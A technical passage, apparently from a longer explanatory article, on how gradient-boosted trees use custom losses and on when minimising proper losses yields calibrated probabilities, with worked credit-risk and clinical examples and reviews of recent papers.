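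One remedy in the documentation is to use the expected Hessian, which is the Hessian averaged over outcomes drawn from the model's own forecast. For the Brier score this is 2p²(1 − p)², which is never negative. XGBoost's developers advise that such substitutes may slow convergence but should still give usable models. XGBoost's built-in multiclass log loss also uses a substitute. Its true Hessian is a full matrix for each case, because raising the probability of one class lowers the others, and XGBoost replaces this matrix with an upper bound that has one number per class.

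The conditions are not absolute, as the library's basic tutorial shows. XGBoost's *Custom Objective and Evaluation Metric* uses squared log error as its example:

½ [ln(F + 1) − ln(y + 1)]²

This loss is undefined for predictions of −1 or below, so the code moves them to just above −1. Its Hessian is also negative when F + 1 is more than about 2.72 times y + 1. Training nevertheless makes steady progress in the example, with the error on test data falling from 1.31 after the first round to 0.93 after the sixth. (The error here is the root mean squared difference between the logarithms.)

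### Convex losses that still diverge

The second-order method can fail even when the loss is smooth and convex. In *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence*, Zozoulenko, Falkowski and colleagues (2026) tested the Charbonnier loss, √(1 + (y − F)²) − 1, which resembles squared error for small errors and absolute error for large ones. On a wine-quality data set, the training loss diverged with trees of depth 4, a learning rate of 1 and no leaf penalty.

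The algebra for a single case shows why. If the prediction is too high by r, the full second-order step changes the error to −r³. An error of 0.5 shrinks to −0.125, but an error of 2 becomes −8 after one step and 512 after two. The loss curve is nearly straight far from its minimum, so the Hessian is tiny and dividing by it gives a very large step. With a learning rate of 0.1, an error of 2 falls to 1. The researchers found that boosting on the wine data converged with that learning rate.

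The curvature of log loss also approaches zero when a forecast is confident and wrong. Suppose a borrower with a forecast of 0.001 defaults and is alone in a leaf. Without a penalty, the leaf value is 1/p = 1,000, which would take the raw score from −6.9 to 993. With λ = 1, the value is just under 1. Friedman reported that LogitBoost often became unstable because it divides by the Hessian of each case separately. A program that divides by the sum of the Hessians in a leaf has this problem only when all of them are close to zero.

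Zozoulenko and colleagues propose a leaf penalty proportional to the square root of the overall size of the gradients, so it is large when the predictions are far off and shrinks as they improve. In their experiment, boosting with this penalty converged at a learning rate of 1, where the plain version diverged. They also prove that it converges for convex losses whose Hessian does not change too abruptly, if the trees continue to approximate the ideal step well enough. Under these conditions, the training loss after k rounds exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by k².

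They prove that the plain method converges under stronger conditions. Log loss does not meet these on its own because its Hessian approaches zero at extreme forecasts, so the proof requires a small enough learning rate and either an added penalty on the raw scores or a limit that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. All these results concern the loss on the training data. The researchers did not test whether the adaptive penalty improves predictions for new cases, and they expect little difference between the two versions at small learning rates.

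They also measured how closely each tree matched the ideal step, using log loss and 10,000 cases from a particle physics data set. Deeper trees matched it better. At every depth, the match was close in the early rounds, then worsened and levelled off because the remaining errors were harder to fit with a small tree.

### Writing a custom loss

A custom loss for XGBoost is a function that takes the raw scores and outcomes and returns two lists of numbers. For log loss it could look like this:

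```
function log_loss_objective(raw_scores, outcomes):
    for each case i:
        p = 1 / (1 + exp(-raw_scores[i]))
        gradient[i] = p - outcomes[i]
        hessian[i]  = p * (1 - p)
    return gradient, hessian
```

The test code for XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, contains nearly identical versions of this function. Other libraries require the same derivatives in different forms. The table also includes YDF (Yggdrasil Decision Forests), and YDF's *Custom loss* describes its requirements.

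| Library | What the user supplies | Second derivatives with several classes |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Gradient and Hessian | One per class |
| LightGBM | Gradient and Hessian | One per class |
| CatBoost | Both derivatives with their signs reversed | A full matrix for each case |
| YDF | Starting prediction, gradient and Hessian, the loss itself, and the function that converts raw scores to predictions | One per class |

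Mistakes are easy to make because libraries use different signs for the gradient and Hessian. For log loss, CatBoost expects a gradient of y − p and a Hessian of −p(1 − p), so a function written for XGBoost needs both signs reversed. YDF's own examples are inconsistent. The Hessian for squared log error has the usual sign, but the Hessian for log loss is p(p − 1), which is negative. A user can check a custom log loss by training a second model with the library's built-in version and comparing the forecasts.

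According to YDF's documentation, approximate derivatives work very well in practice. Users can have JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, calculate the derivatives from the formula for the loss instead of deriving them by hand. Training with a custom loss in YDF is often about 10 per cent slower than with a built-in one.

With a custom loss, XGBoost has no link function to apply, so it passes raw scores to the user's function, as LightGBM does, and the user must convert them to probabilities. The same conversion is needed before a lender compares a forecast with its threshold. A lender with a threshold of 0.10 could mistake a raw score of 0.05 for a safe 5 per cent risk, but that score corresponds to a default probability of 0.51. Even after the right conversion, the result estimates the default probability only if the loss rewards such estimates, and a program that receives only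 gradients and Hessians does not check this.

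## Which losses let boosted trees recover probabilities

A user can check a custom loss by hand, using only its gradients. Suppose that at raw score F a case has gradient g₁ if the outcome is positive and g₀ if it is negative. If the true probability is q, the average gradient is

q g₁ + (1 − q) g₀

At the best raw score this average is zero, and solving for q gives

q = g₀ / (g₀ − g₁)

For a loss that raises the score after every positive and lowers it after every negative, this formula assigns a probability to each raw score F. If that probability always increases with F, each raw score is optimal for exactly one probability, which the user can recover.

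### Proper composite losses

The standard way to build a loss that lets boosted trees recover probabilities is to combine a strictly proper loss with an invertible link. The result is called a proper composite loss. The trees' outputs sum to a raw score F, the link converts F to a probability p, and the proper loss is computed on p. The expected loss is lowest when p equals the true probability q, and because the link is invertible, only one raw score gives that p. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, count log loss, squared error and the loss used in early boosting methods among the proper scoring rules.

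In theory, any invertible link leads to the same probabilities. The choice matters for training, because the gradient with respect to F is the derivative of the loss with respect to p, multiplied by the slope of p in F. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which for log loss cancels the denominator and leaves the gradient from the previous section:

(p − y)/(p(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p − y

Its Hessian, p(1 − p), is positive for every forecast strictly between 0 and 1.

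Every smooth, strictly proper loss has one link that produces this cancellation, F = −H′(p), where H(p) is again the expected loss of an honest forecast. For log loss, this link is the log-odds. For the Brier score, it is F = 2p − 1, so p = (F + 1)/2 and the Hessian is a constant 0.5. But a sum of trees can then produce raw scores above 1 or below −1, which don't correspond to any probability.

### Softmax for several classes

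With K classes, the ensemble produces K raw scores for each case, and the softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_k = e^(F_k) / (e^(F_1) + … + e^(F_K))

*On Loss Functions and Regret Bounds for Multi-category Classification* (2020) gives the softmax as the typical link for a composite loss with several classes. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the scores are unique only if the user fixes one of them or their sum.

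The log loss is −ln p_c for the class c that occurred. Its gradient is p_c − 1 for that class and p_k for each other class k, so the gradients always sum to zero. If a model gives a borrower probabilities of 0.6 for repaying on time, 0.2 for repaying late and 0.2 for defaulting, and the borrower defaults, the gradients are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.8.

The Hessian is a matrix with p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal and −p_j p_k elsewhere. The example code in XGBoost's documentation replaces it with 2p_k(1 − p_k) for each class, which is the sum of the absolute values in that class's row. With two classes, the doubling halves the step each score takes, but the two scores move in opposite directions. Without a leaf penalty, the difference between them therefore changes by as much as the single score in the ordinary binary model.

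### The Brier score through the sigmoid

The Brier score remains strictly proper after the sigmoid, but nothing cancels. Its gradient is 2(p − y)p(1 − p), and for a negative case the Hessian is

2p²(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

which is negative once p exceeds 2/3. The previous section described the matching problem for positives below 1/3, where XGBoost clips the Hessian.

The gradient of the Brier score also shrinks when a forecast is badly wrong. For a borrower who repays, it peaks at 0.296 when the forecast default probability is 2/3, then falls to 0.090 at a forecast of 0.95 and 0.020 at 0.99. The gradient of log loss keeps growing, reaching 0.95 and 0.99 at those same two forecasts. A booster trained on the Brier score therefore corrects some of its worst errors the least.

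The target is still correct because the gradient, averaged over outcomes, is 2p(1 − p)(p − q), which changes sign only at p = q. However, steps that divide by the Hessian have difficulty reaching that point.

### Exponential loss and hinge loss

AdaBoost, a boosting method older than gradient boosting, minimises the exponential loss, which is e^(−F) for a positive case and e^F for a negative one. No probability appears in it, but the gradients are −e^(−F) and e^F, so the formula gives

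q = e^F / (e^F + e^(−F)) = 1/(1 + e^(−2F))

The best raw score is therefore half the log-odds. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) credits this result to Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, and calls the formula for converting scores to probabilities the logistic correction. Applying the ordinary sigmoid, without the factor of 2, turns a default risk of 0.10 into 0.25. The correction assumes that the raw scores are near their best values for the whole population. The paper notes that trees powerful enough to separate the training data perfectly push the corrected probabilities to 0 or 1.

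Exponential loss, written as a function of the forecast probability, is the square root of the odds against the outcome that occurred. A default with a forecast probability of 0.001 gives a loss of 31.6, compared with 6.9 under log loss. Both losses give a weight of 4 to a decision threshold of 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.01 the weight is about 508 for exponential loss and 101 for log loss. One mislabelled borrower can therefore shift a model trained with exponential loss much more than one trained with log loss.

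Hinge loss, best known from support vector machines, is the larger of 0 and 1 − F for a positive case and the larger of 0 and 1 + F for a negative one. When F is between −1 and 1, the gradient is −1 for a positive case and 1 for a negative one, so the formula gives q = 0.5 for every raw score in that range. For any other q, the expected loss is lowest at a score of 1 if q is above 0.5 and at −1 if it is below. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore lead to the same score, and the probability cannot be recovered from it. The lender's two groups of applicants, with risks of 0.02 and 0.18, would both get −1.

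### Weighting the positives

Analysts who predict rare events often give positives extra weight, which XGBoost users can do with a setting called scale_pos_weight. If each positive counts w times, the expected value of any proper score becomes

w q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0)

Dividing by wq + 1 − q doesn't change the best p, and it turns the expression into the ordinary expected score of someone who believes the probability is

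wq / (wq + 1 − q)

If the score is strictly proper, this is the forecast that minimises it. With w = 9, a true probability of 0.10 becomes a forecast of 0.5. In log-odds, the weight adds ln w to every forecast. The inverse correction is

q = p / (p + w(1 − p))

which for log loss amounts to subtracting ln w from the raw score before applying the sigmoid.

With a weight of 9, the lender's two groups get forecasts of about 0.16 and 0.66. Both exceed 0.10, so if the lender keeps that threshold, it refuses everybody and makes no profit. A threshold of 0.5 would restore the right decisions, because the weight turns a probability of 0.10 into a forecast of exactly 0.5.

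*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital warning system in which 4.4 per cent of the time windows contain an event. Its developers train XGBoost with a weight of about 22 on events but reject oversampling because it would distort the base rate. The weight has the same effect, since counting a case 22 times gives the same total loss as copying it 22 times. Either way, the optimal forecast for a patient of average risk is about 0.50. Recalibrating on data with the real event rate could remove either distortion.

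### Oversampling and undersampling

Random oversampling duplicates positives, so it works like weighting each positive by the average number of copies. Random undersampling keeps a fraction β of the negatives, which works like weighting each positive by 1/β. If 4 per cent of cases are positive, balancing the classes is equivalent to giving each positive a weight of 24, which should add ln 24, or 3.18, to the log-odds.

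In *Tipping the Balance* (2026), Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues tested these methods on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on balanced versions, and evaluated it on data with the original mix of outcomes. Their measures include the calibration intercept, which is ideally 0 and is negative when forecasts are too high. The table compares the intercepts they measured for three boosted models with the intercept that the weighting formula predicts.

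| Outcome | Brier score, original | Brier score, oversampled | Intercept, original | Intercept, predicted | Intercept, oversampled | Intercept, undersampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes | 0.027 | 0.162 | −0.20 | −3.25 | −3.27 | −3.42 |
| Survival of sepsis | 0.067 | 0.225 | −0.46 | 2.55 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Death in intensive care within 48 hours | 0.034 | 0.037 | −0.05 | −2.69 | −0.91 | −3.16 |

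The predictions assume that the intercept and the calibration slope come from the same regression, so the shift in log-odds is multiplied by the slope. For diabetes and sepsis they are almost exact. (Survival is the common outcome, so balancing lowers its forecasts and the intercept is positive.)

In the intensive-care data, oversampling produced only about a third of the predicted shift. A likely reason is that the trees fitted the training data closely. A leaf that contains only deaths has an observed frequency of 1 however many copies of each death it holds, so copies make little difference once the trees have separated the two outcomes. Undersampling removes some survivors from the data, and its effect was at least as large as predicted. The sepsis model had only three features (age, sex and the number of sepsis episodes), so its trees could do little to separate individual patients.

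The same mechanism may explain a puzzling result in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026). Liu trained random forests and boosted trees on five data sets with between 1.9 and 70 negatives per positive. Undersampling raised the average ECE from 0.052 to 0.186, but oversampling raised it only to 0.064 and class weights only to 0.058. Liu attributes the harm to altering the data rather than to rebalancing the loss, and recommends weights to users who need calibrated probabilities. Oversampling also alters the data, though, so this explanation doesn't account for its small effect. Neither the forests nor the boosted trees had a depth limit, so they may have separated many of the training cases. A lender who uses shallow trees should expect a shift much closer to the full one.

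Undersampling harmed calibration most on the data set with 70 negatives per positive, where the ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the size of the remaining training set, about 50 cases, because another sample of that size gave an ECE of 0.397. But that sample was also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balancing. With 1.4 per cent positives, a model that predicted 0.5 for every case would have an ECE of 0.486 regardless of how many cases it was trained on.

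### Limits of the inverse correction

The same formula corrects for undersampling, with w = 1/β. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, which covers logistic regression and tree-based models, finds that uncorrected models are very poorly calibrated and proposes a similar plug-in correction.

The formula is reliable only if the model's output is close to the optimum for the resampled data. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, tested it on forecasts of human-caused wildfires in part of Alberta, where 0.06 per cent of the training cases were positive. They undersampled the negatives, trained random forests with pure leaves and applied the formula. The predicted total number of fires rose with the number of features each split could consider and with the sampling rate,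 though it should have depended on neither. The highest total was more than 40 per cent above the lowest.

A simulation with β = 0.03 helps to explain why. Two forests that differed only in the number of features per split had maximum forecasts of 0.984 and 0.952, which the correction changed to 0.649 and 0.373. Forecasts near 1 are close together in probability but far apart in log-odds, so the gap in probability widens when the correction subtracts a constant from the log-odds. A boosted model with errors in its highest raw scores would have the same problem.

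SMOTE, a popular alternative to random oversampling, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. This changes both the share of positives and the distribution of their feature values, but the weighting formula corrects only for the share. In Liu's experiments with boosted trees, the formula did not improve the ECE after SMOTE, which was 0.096 with the formula and 0.090 without it. On one data set, the ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Liu attributes this to the interpolation but calls the explanation an intuitive hypothesis. Alternatively, the flexible trees' forecasts may have shifted by less than the formula subtracts, leaving the corrected forecasts too low.

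Recalibration on untouched data doesn't depend on a formula, but the simulation study *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025) found that recalibration could not always correct the overestimated risks. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reports that none of the 71 empirical studies it reviewed measured calibration.

### Focal loss

Focal loss reduces the influence of cases that the model already predicts well. It multiplies the log loss by a power of the probability given to the outcome that did not occur:

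−(1 − p)^γ ln p for a positive, −p^γ ln(1 − p) for a negative

With γ = 0, focal loss is log loss. With γ = 2, the focal loss on a positive example is 1 per cent of its log loss when the forecast probability is 0.9, and 81 per cent when it is 0.1.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that the minimiser always picks the likelier class but that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. For yes-or-no events, the optimal forecast is closer to one half than the true probability, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. They also derive an exact correction. Let

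h(v) = v / [(1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v]

Then the true probability is

q = h(p) / (h(p) + h(1 − p))

The rule based on the two gradients gives the same answer. With γ = 2, a forecast of 0.10 corresponds to a true probability of 0.0026. The table shows the outputs of a perfectly trained model for three true default risks when the user applies the ordinary sigmoid without correction.

| Training loss | Risk 0.02 | Risk 0.10 | Risk 0.18 | Recoverable? |
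|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Already correct |
| Exponential loss | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Log loss, defaults weighted by 9 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Hinge loss | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | No |

Focal loss is also awkward to boost. With γ = 2, the Hessian for a positive case is negative when the forecast is below about 0.06.

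Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the correction on neural networks that classify images. It greatly improved the ECE on a data set of house numbers but worsened it on one of everyday objects, and it worked less well for larger networks and smaller training sets. They suggest that these networks had overfitted and never reached the minimiser that the correction assumes. Focal loss's pull towards one half can then offset overconfidence, so focal loss without the correction sometimes gave better calibration than log loss. In additional tests on 30 data sets, log loss was better on most. Boosted trees can overfit too, but these experiments don't show whether focal loss would help them.

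### Ranking and fixed decisions

Someone who needs only a ranking, such as a bank that can investigate just 100 suspicious payments, can do without calibrated probabilities. For yes-or-no events, the optimal forecasts under class weights or focal loss rise with the true probability, so they rank cases in the same order as the optimal forecasts under log loss. Any improvement in ranking over log loss must therefore come from how a limited model learns from limited data.

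The evidence that class weights and resampling improve ranking is mixed. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random positive gets a higher forecast than a random negative. In Liu's experiments, class weights raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.861 and SMOTE raised it to 0.867, although one of the five data sets had only 34 positives. Andersen and colleagues found no general benefit. The median AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, and the change with undersampling was not statistically significant. Their one clear gain came from a random forest trained on 3.7 million blood-glucose records, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118.

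When studies report that resampling improves predicted labels, the gain often comes from the choice of cutoff. Liu found that every form of resampling raised the F1 score, which summarises how well a model identifies positives, but all the models used a cutoff of 0.5. That cutoff suits a balanced model and is usually too high for an unweighted model of a rare event. Andersen and colleagues and *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* both point out that moving the cutoff can achieve much the same result without distorting the probabilities.

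Weights are easier to justify when the model is too simple to get every probability right. Weighted log loss followed by the inverse correction is a proper composite loss, but with weight w on positives, it multiplies plain log loss's emphasis on threshold t by w/(1 + (w − 1)t). With w = 9, that factor is 8.3 at a threshold of 0.01, 5 at 0.10 and 1.1 at 0.90. A lender with a low threshold may accept worse forecasts for applicants it would refuse anyway. Undersampling can also make training practical when there are millions of negatives.

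If the lender will always use the same threshold t, it can choose w = (1 − t)/t and approve everyone whose forecast is below 0.5, without correcting the forecasts. For t = 0.10, the weight is 9. But if smaller losses on bad loans raised the threshold to 0.20, the matching cutoff for the weighted forecasts would be 0.69. A lender who still used 0.5 would turn away profitable applicants with risks between 0.10 and 0.20.

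## When minimising a proper loss guarantees calibration

The previous section assumed that every raw score could take the value that minimises its expected loss, in which case a strictly proper loss leads to the true probabilities, which are calibrated. In practice, training searches a restricted set of models, such as all trees with eight leaves or all sums of 500 small trees. Usually no model in the set gives the true probabilities, and the one with the lowest expected loss may or may not be calibrated.

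### A miscalibrated logistic regression

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with one feature, x, and two equally common classes. x is uniformly distributed between −3 and 1 for negatives and between −1 and 3 for positives. Every case below −1 is therefore negative, every case above 1 is positive, and the two classes are equally common in between.

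Logistic regression must model the log-odds as a straight line, a + bx. With unlimited data, the log loss is lowest when a is 0 and b is about 1.45. The table compares the resulting forecasts with those of a tree that splits at −1 and 1.

| Range of x | Share of cases | True probability | Logistic regression | Tree with three leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1 | 25% | 0 | 0.01 to 0.19 | 0 |
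| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 to 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 1 |
| Expected log loss | | 0.347 | 0.424 | 0.347 |

Half of the cases that the logistic regression scores at 0.80 are positive, while all of those it scores at 0.82 are. Its expected calibration error is about 0.12. A constant forecast of 0.5 also belongs to the logistic family and is perfectly calibrated, but its log loss of 0.693 is higher than the fitted model's, so minimising the loss does not select it. This example, from Błasiok and colleagues, shows that logistic regression is not well calibrated in general. They quote the scikit-learn user guide as saying that it is well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly.

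A greedy algorithm would find the three-leaf tree. Its first split, at either −1 or 1, lowers the log loss from 0.693 to 0.477, and its second lowers it to 0.347. The example favours trees because the true probability changes in steps. If that probability had followed a sigmoid, the logistic regression would have matched it exactly, and the tree would have given only the average probability in each leaf, though it would still have been calibrated.

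### The relabelling theorem

Błasiok and colleagues start from a theorem that explains the difference between the two models. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its forecasts lowers its expected loss.

The proof uses only the earlier split of the loss into calibration and refinement error. The best relabelling replaces each forecast p with its group's frequency c. This lowers the expected loss by the average of d(p, c), the extra expected loss from reporting p instead of c. For a strictly proper loss, d(p, c) is zero when p equals c and positive otherwise, so the best relabelling leaves the expected loss unchanged exactly when the model is calibrated.

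A model can pass this test even if its loss is far above the minimum. For example, a model that always predicts the base rate passes because its only forecast is right on average.

The theorem also implies that the model with the lowest loss in a set is calibrated if the set contains every relabelling of each of its members. If that model were miscalibrated, some relabelling of it would have a lower loss and would also be in the set, which is a contradiction. The logistic family does not contain every relabelling of its members. The relabelling that would correct the example turns forecasts below 0.19 into 0, those above 0.81 into 1 and the rest into 0.5, and no straight line in the log-odds can produce those steps.

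### Small errors and small gains

Few models pass the test exactly, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for models that nearly pass. It allows only gentle relabellings, which add a correction η(p) to each forecast p. The corrections for two forecasts may not differ by more than the forecasts themselves. The post-processing gap is the largest fall in the expected Brier score that such a relabelling can achieve. If smCE is the smooth calibration error, then

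smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 smCE

Both inequalities come from expanding a square. The correction lowers the expected Brier score by

2 × average of η(p)(Y − p) − average of η(p)²

The first average is at most smCE, by the definition of that measure, and the second cannot be negative. The gap is therefore at most 2 smCE. For the other inequality, let β be the smooth calibration error and w the weights that attain it, and use the correction βw(p). The first term is then 2β². The second is at most β², because the weights lie between −1 and 1, so the score falls by at least β². (If a corrected forecast falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearer end lowers the score further.)

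In the earlier example with forecasts of 0.9 and 0.2, the smooth calibration error was 0.10. The best relabelling changed 0.9 to 0.7, which is smooth enough to be allowed, and lowered the Brier score by 0.02. This reduction lies between the limits of 0.01 and 0.20.

The first inequality is more useful in practice. If no gentle remapping of a model's predictions can lower its expected Brier score by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. The bound is the square root of the possible improvement, so the guarantee is weak when larger improvements are possible. For example, a possible improvement of 0.01 still allows an error of 0.10.

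For log loss, the correction must be applied to the raw score, because a slight change in a probability near 0 can change log loss without limit. The correction can shift the raw score by up to 4 in either direction, and the possible gain in log loss then lies between 2s² and 4s. Here s is a version of smooth calibration error whose weights depend on the raw score, and it is never smaller than the ordinary version. If the possible gain is 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is therefore again at most 0.01.

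### One tree and a sum of trees

Relabelling the forecasts of a single decision tree always gives another tree with the same splits. The forecasts are the numbers in the leaves, so changing 0.9 to 0.7 only means rewriting the leaves that contain 0.9. This argument still holds when the number of leaves is limited, because relabelling adds no leaves. A penalty on large leaf values undermines it, because the penalty can keep a leaf's forecast away from the observed frequency in that leaf.

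A tree that predicts the frequency in each leaf is therefore calibrated on the data used to compute those frequencies, whatever its splits. For a fully grown tree, those data are the training cases, and the earlier sections showed how badly its forecasts of 0 and 1 can perform on new cases.

In a boosted ensemble, the forecast depends on a sum of leaf values from many trees. Changing one leaf's value changes the forecast for every case that reaches it, including cases with quite different forecasts. Suppose a lender checks applicants for two warning signs, and the four combinations of present and absent are equally common. The true risk of default is 0.68 for applicants with both signs and 0.12 for everyone else. The table shows what happens if the lender boosts trees with one split each, using unlimited data and any number of rounds.

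| Warning signs | Share of applicants | True risk | Best sum of one-split trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| One | 50% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Both | 25% | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Each one-split tree uses a single sign, so the sum can only give each sign a fixed effect, which here multiplies the odds of default by six. The forecasts are right on average across all applicants, across those with the first sign, and across those with the second, so no further one-split tree can lower the loss. However, replacing the forecasts of 0.04 and 0.20 with 0.12, and 0.60 with 0.68, would lower it. With a threshold of 0.10, the lender accepts everyone without a warning sign and loses an expected 200 pounds on each of those loans.

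Trees with two levels of splits would solve this case, because they can single out applicants with both signs. Letting later trees split on the forecast itself would also solve it. In the example, a split between 0.20 and 0.60 is enough.

Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, build a correction method on this idea. They aim for multicalibration, which is calibration within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. They boost depth-two trees that can split on an existing model's forecast and on group membership. They prove that sums of such trees can make any adjustment at each forecast value, with a separate adjustment for each group.

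Jin and colleagues' guarantee depends on how much a second run of the procedure would further lower the expected Brier score. If this reduction is at most ε, the calibration error within any group, weighted by the group's size, is at most √ε plus an allowance for rounding the forecasts to a finite set of values. For example, if ε is 0.0001, the limit is 0.01 plus the rounding allowance. An analyst can estimate ε by running the procedure again, and Jin and colleagues found it small on all their data sets.

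### Calibration error as a correlation with the gradient

Ordinary boosting does not use its own forecast as a feature. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda study when it can still reach a small calibration error, and how fast.

They begin with the gradient of log loss, p − y. For n training cases with raw scores F_i, the version of smooth calibration error for log loss is

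largest value of (1/n) × sum of h(F_i)(y_i − p_i)

over weights h that lie between −1 and 1 and change slowly with the raw score. Calibration error on the training data is therefore a correlation between the negative gradient and some function of the raw score. Each round of boosting also looks for a correlation with the negative gradient, but it searches among trees. If the trees can imitate h, a large calibration error leaves the next tree with something to gain.

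In the example with two warning signs, the average negative gradients are 0.08 for applicants with no sign, −0.08 for those with one and 0.08 for those with both. A one-split tree cannot reproduce this pattern, although a function of the raw score can.

Futami and Nitanda analyse a modified form of boosting. Each round picks the tree that correlates best with the negative gradient, among trees of depth m whose outputs lie between −B and B. It then moves the raw score part of the way towards that tree:

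new F = F + (tree − F)/(t + 2)

where t counts the rounds from 0. After T rounds, the raw score is the sum of the T trees' outputs divided by T + 1, so this scheme averages its trees where ordinary boosting adds them up.

Their theorem shows that, for trees whose depth is at least the number of features, the lowest training calibration error over the first T rounds is at most a constant times B²/(T + 2). The constant in the proof is 6 and B must be at least 2, so the smallest possible bound is 24/(T + 2), which is 0.10 after 238 rounds and 0.01 after 2,398.

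### Problems with the bound

As stated, the theorem cannot hold for every data set, because averaging limits the forecasts. With B = 2, the raw score stays between −2 and 2, and the probability between 0.119 and 0.881. If 10 per cent of the lender's past borrowers defaulted, the average forecast would be at least 0.019 too high in every round, so the calibration error could never be less than 0.019. But the theorem's bound on that error falls below 0.019 after about 1,250 rounds. A larger B loosens the limit on the forecasts but also raises the bound.

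The proof wrongly assumes that the ensemble built so far uses at most half of the permitted weight, leaving room for a correction. With the stated step sizes, the ensemble uses T/(T + 1) of that weight. The proof also uses a separate combination of trees for each training case, although the inequality it relies on compares the new tree with one combination for all cases. The 1/T rate does describe how quickly the gains still available from the scheme's own trees shrink. Turning this into a rate for calibration error also requires assuming that those trees can make the necessary correction within their limits.

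For new cases from the same population, Futami and Nitanda add terms that shrink as the training set grows. The largest of them is proportional to

√(2^m × ((ln 2n)⁵ + ln d) / n)

where d is the number of features. It reflects the complexity of the trees, since a tree of depth m can have 2^m leaves. For a lender with a million past loans, ten features and trees of depth ten, the expression equals about 26, before multiplication by an unspecified constant. Smooth calibration error never exceeds 1, so the bound says nothing about such a lender. It is informative only about the long run, in which the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

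The guarantee applies to the best round, which may not be the last, so an analyst would have to measure calibration error on the training data after every round and keep the model with the lowest error. Smooth calibration error covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so a lender that wants to predict late repayment as a third outcome would need a different theory.

### Experiments with shallow and deep trees

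The depth condition is the furthest from normal practice. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees often give well-calibrated forecasts. They tested whether the condition matters by running their modified boosting on artificial data with two features and 200 training cases, repeating each experiment ten times.

With trees of depth 3, the log loss and the smooth calibration error on the training data both fell as the number of rounds grew. On test data, they did not always fall, which is the usual sign of overfitting. As the training set grew and the number of rounds increased in proportion to the square root of its size, calibration on test data improved steadily.

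Trees of depth 1 violate the condition but gave similar results. These data were unlikely to reveal a problem, because the two features were independent and normally distributed within each class. The true log-odds are therefore a function of the first feature plus a function of the second, and sums of one-split trees can approximate any such function. Data with an interaction, as in the example of the two warning signs, would have been a harder test.

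The other comparison used breast cancer data with 30 features. Training calibration error fell steadily with trees of both depth 3 and depth 30. This is better evidence that the condition is stricter than necessary, although it comes from one data set.

### When the population changes

All these guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the training data. A lender that minimises a loss on past loans therefore has no guarantee that its forecasts for next year's applicants will be calibrated.

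Sometimes only the mix of applicants changes, while the risk for each combination of features stays the same. A model that predicted those risks exactly would remain calibrated, but one that is right only on average may not. Suppose that a quarter of the cases with a prediction of 0.7 have a true probability of 0.4 and the rest have 0.8. If the two kinds become equally common, only 60 per cent of these cases will be positive. If the risks change, even a model that predicted the old risks exactly is wrong.

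Multicalibration gives some protection against a change in the mix of groups, because a model that is calibrated within each group stays calibrated when the groups' sizes change. It does not protect against changes in the risks within the groups. According to *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), theory predicts gains when the groups or functions used in the calibration approximate the shift well.

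In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained gradient boosting, random forest and logistic regression models on 134,804 LendingClub loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6 to 23.3 per cent between those years. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but their probabilities no longer matched how often borrowers defaulted.

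The researchers then added a constant to every raw score so that the average forecast matched the 2016 default rate, which greatly reduced the mismatch. For a rise in defaults of this size, the constant is about 0.5, which turns a forecast of 0.07 into 0.11 and moves an applicant above the lender's threshold of 0.10. Because the correction needs the 2016 outcomes, it can only be used to diagnose the problem afterwards. Shoeibi and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. When they artificially altered some outcomes to change the relation between features and default, their tests detected only the larger alterations, so the tests could have missed a small real change.

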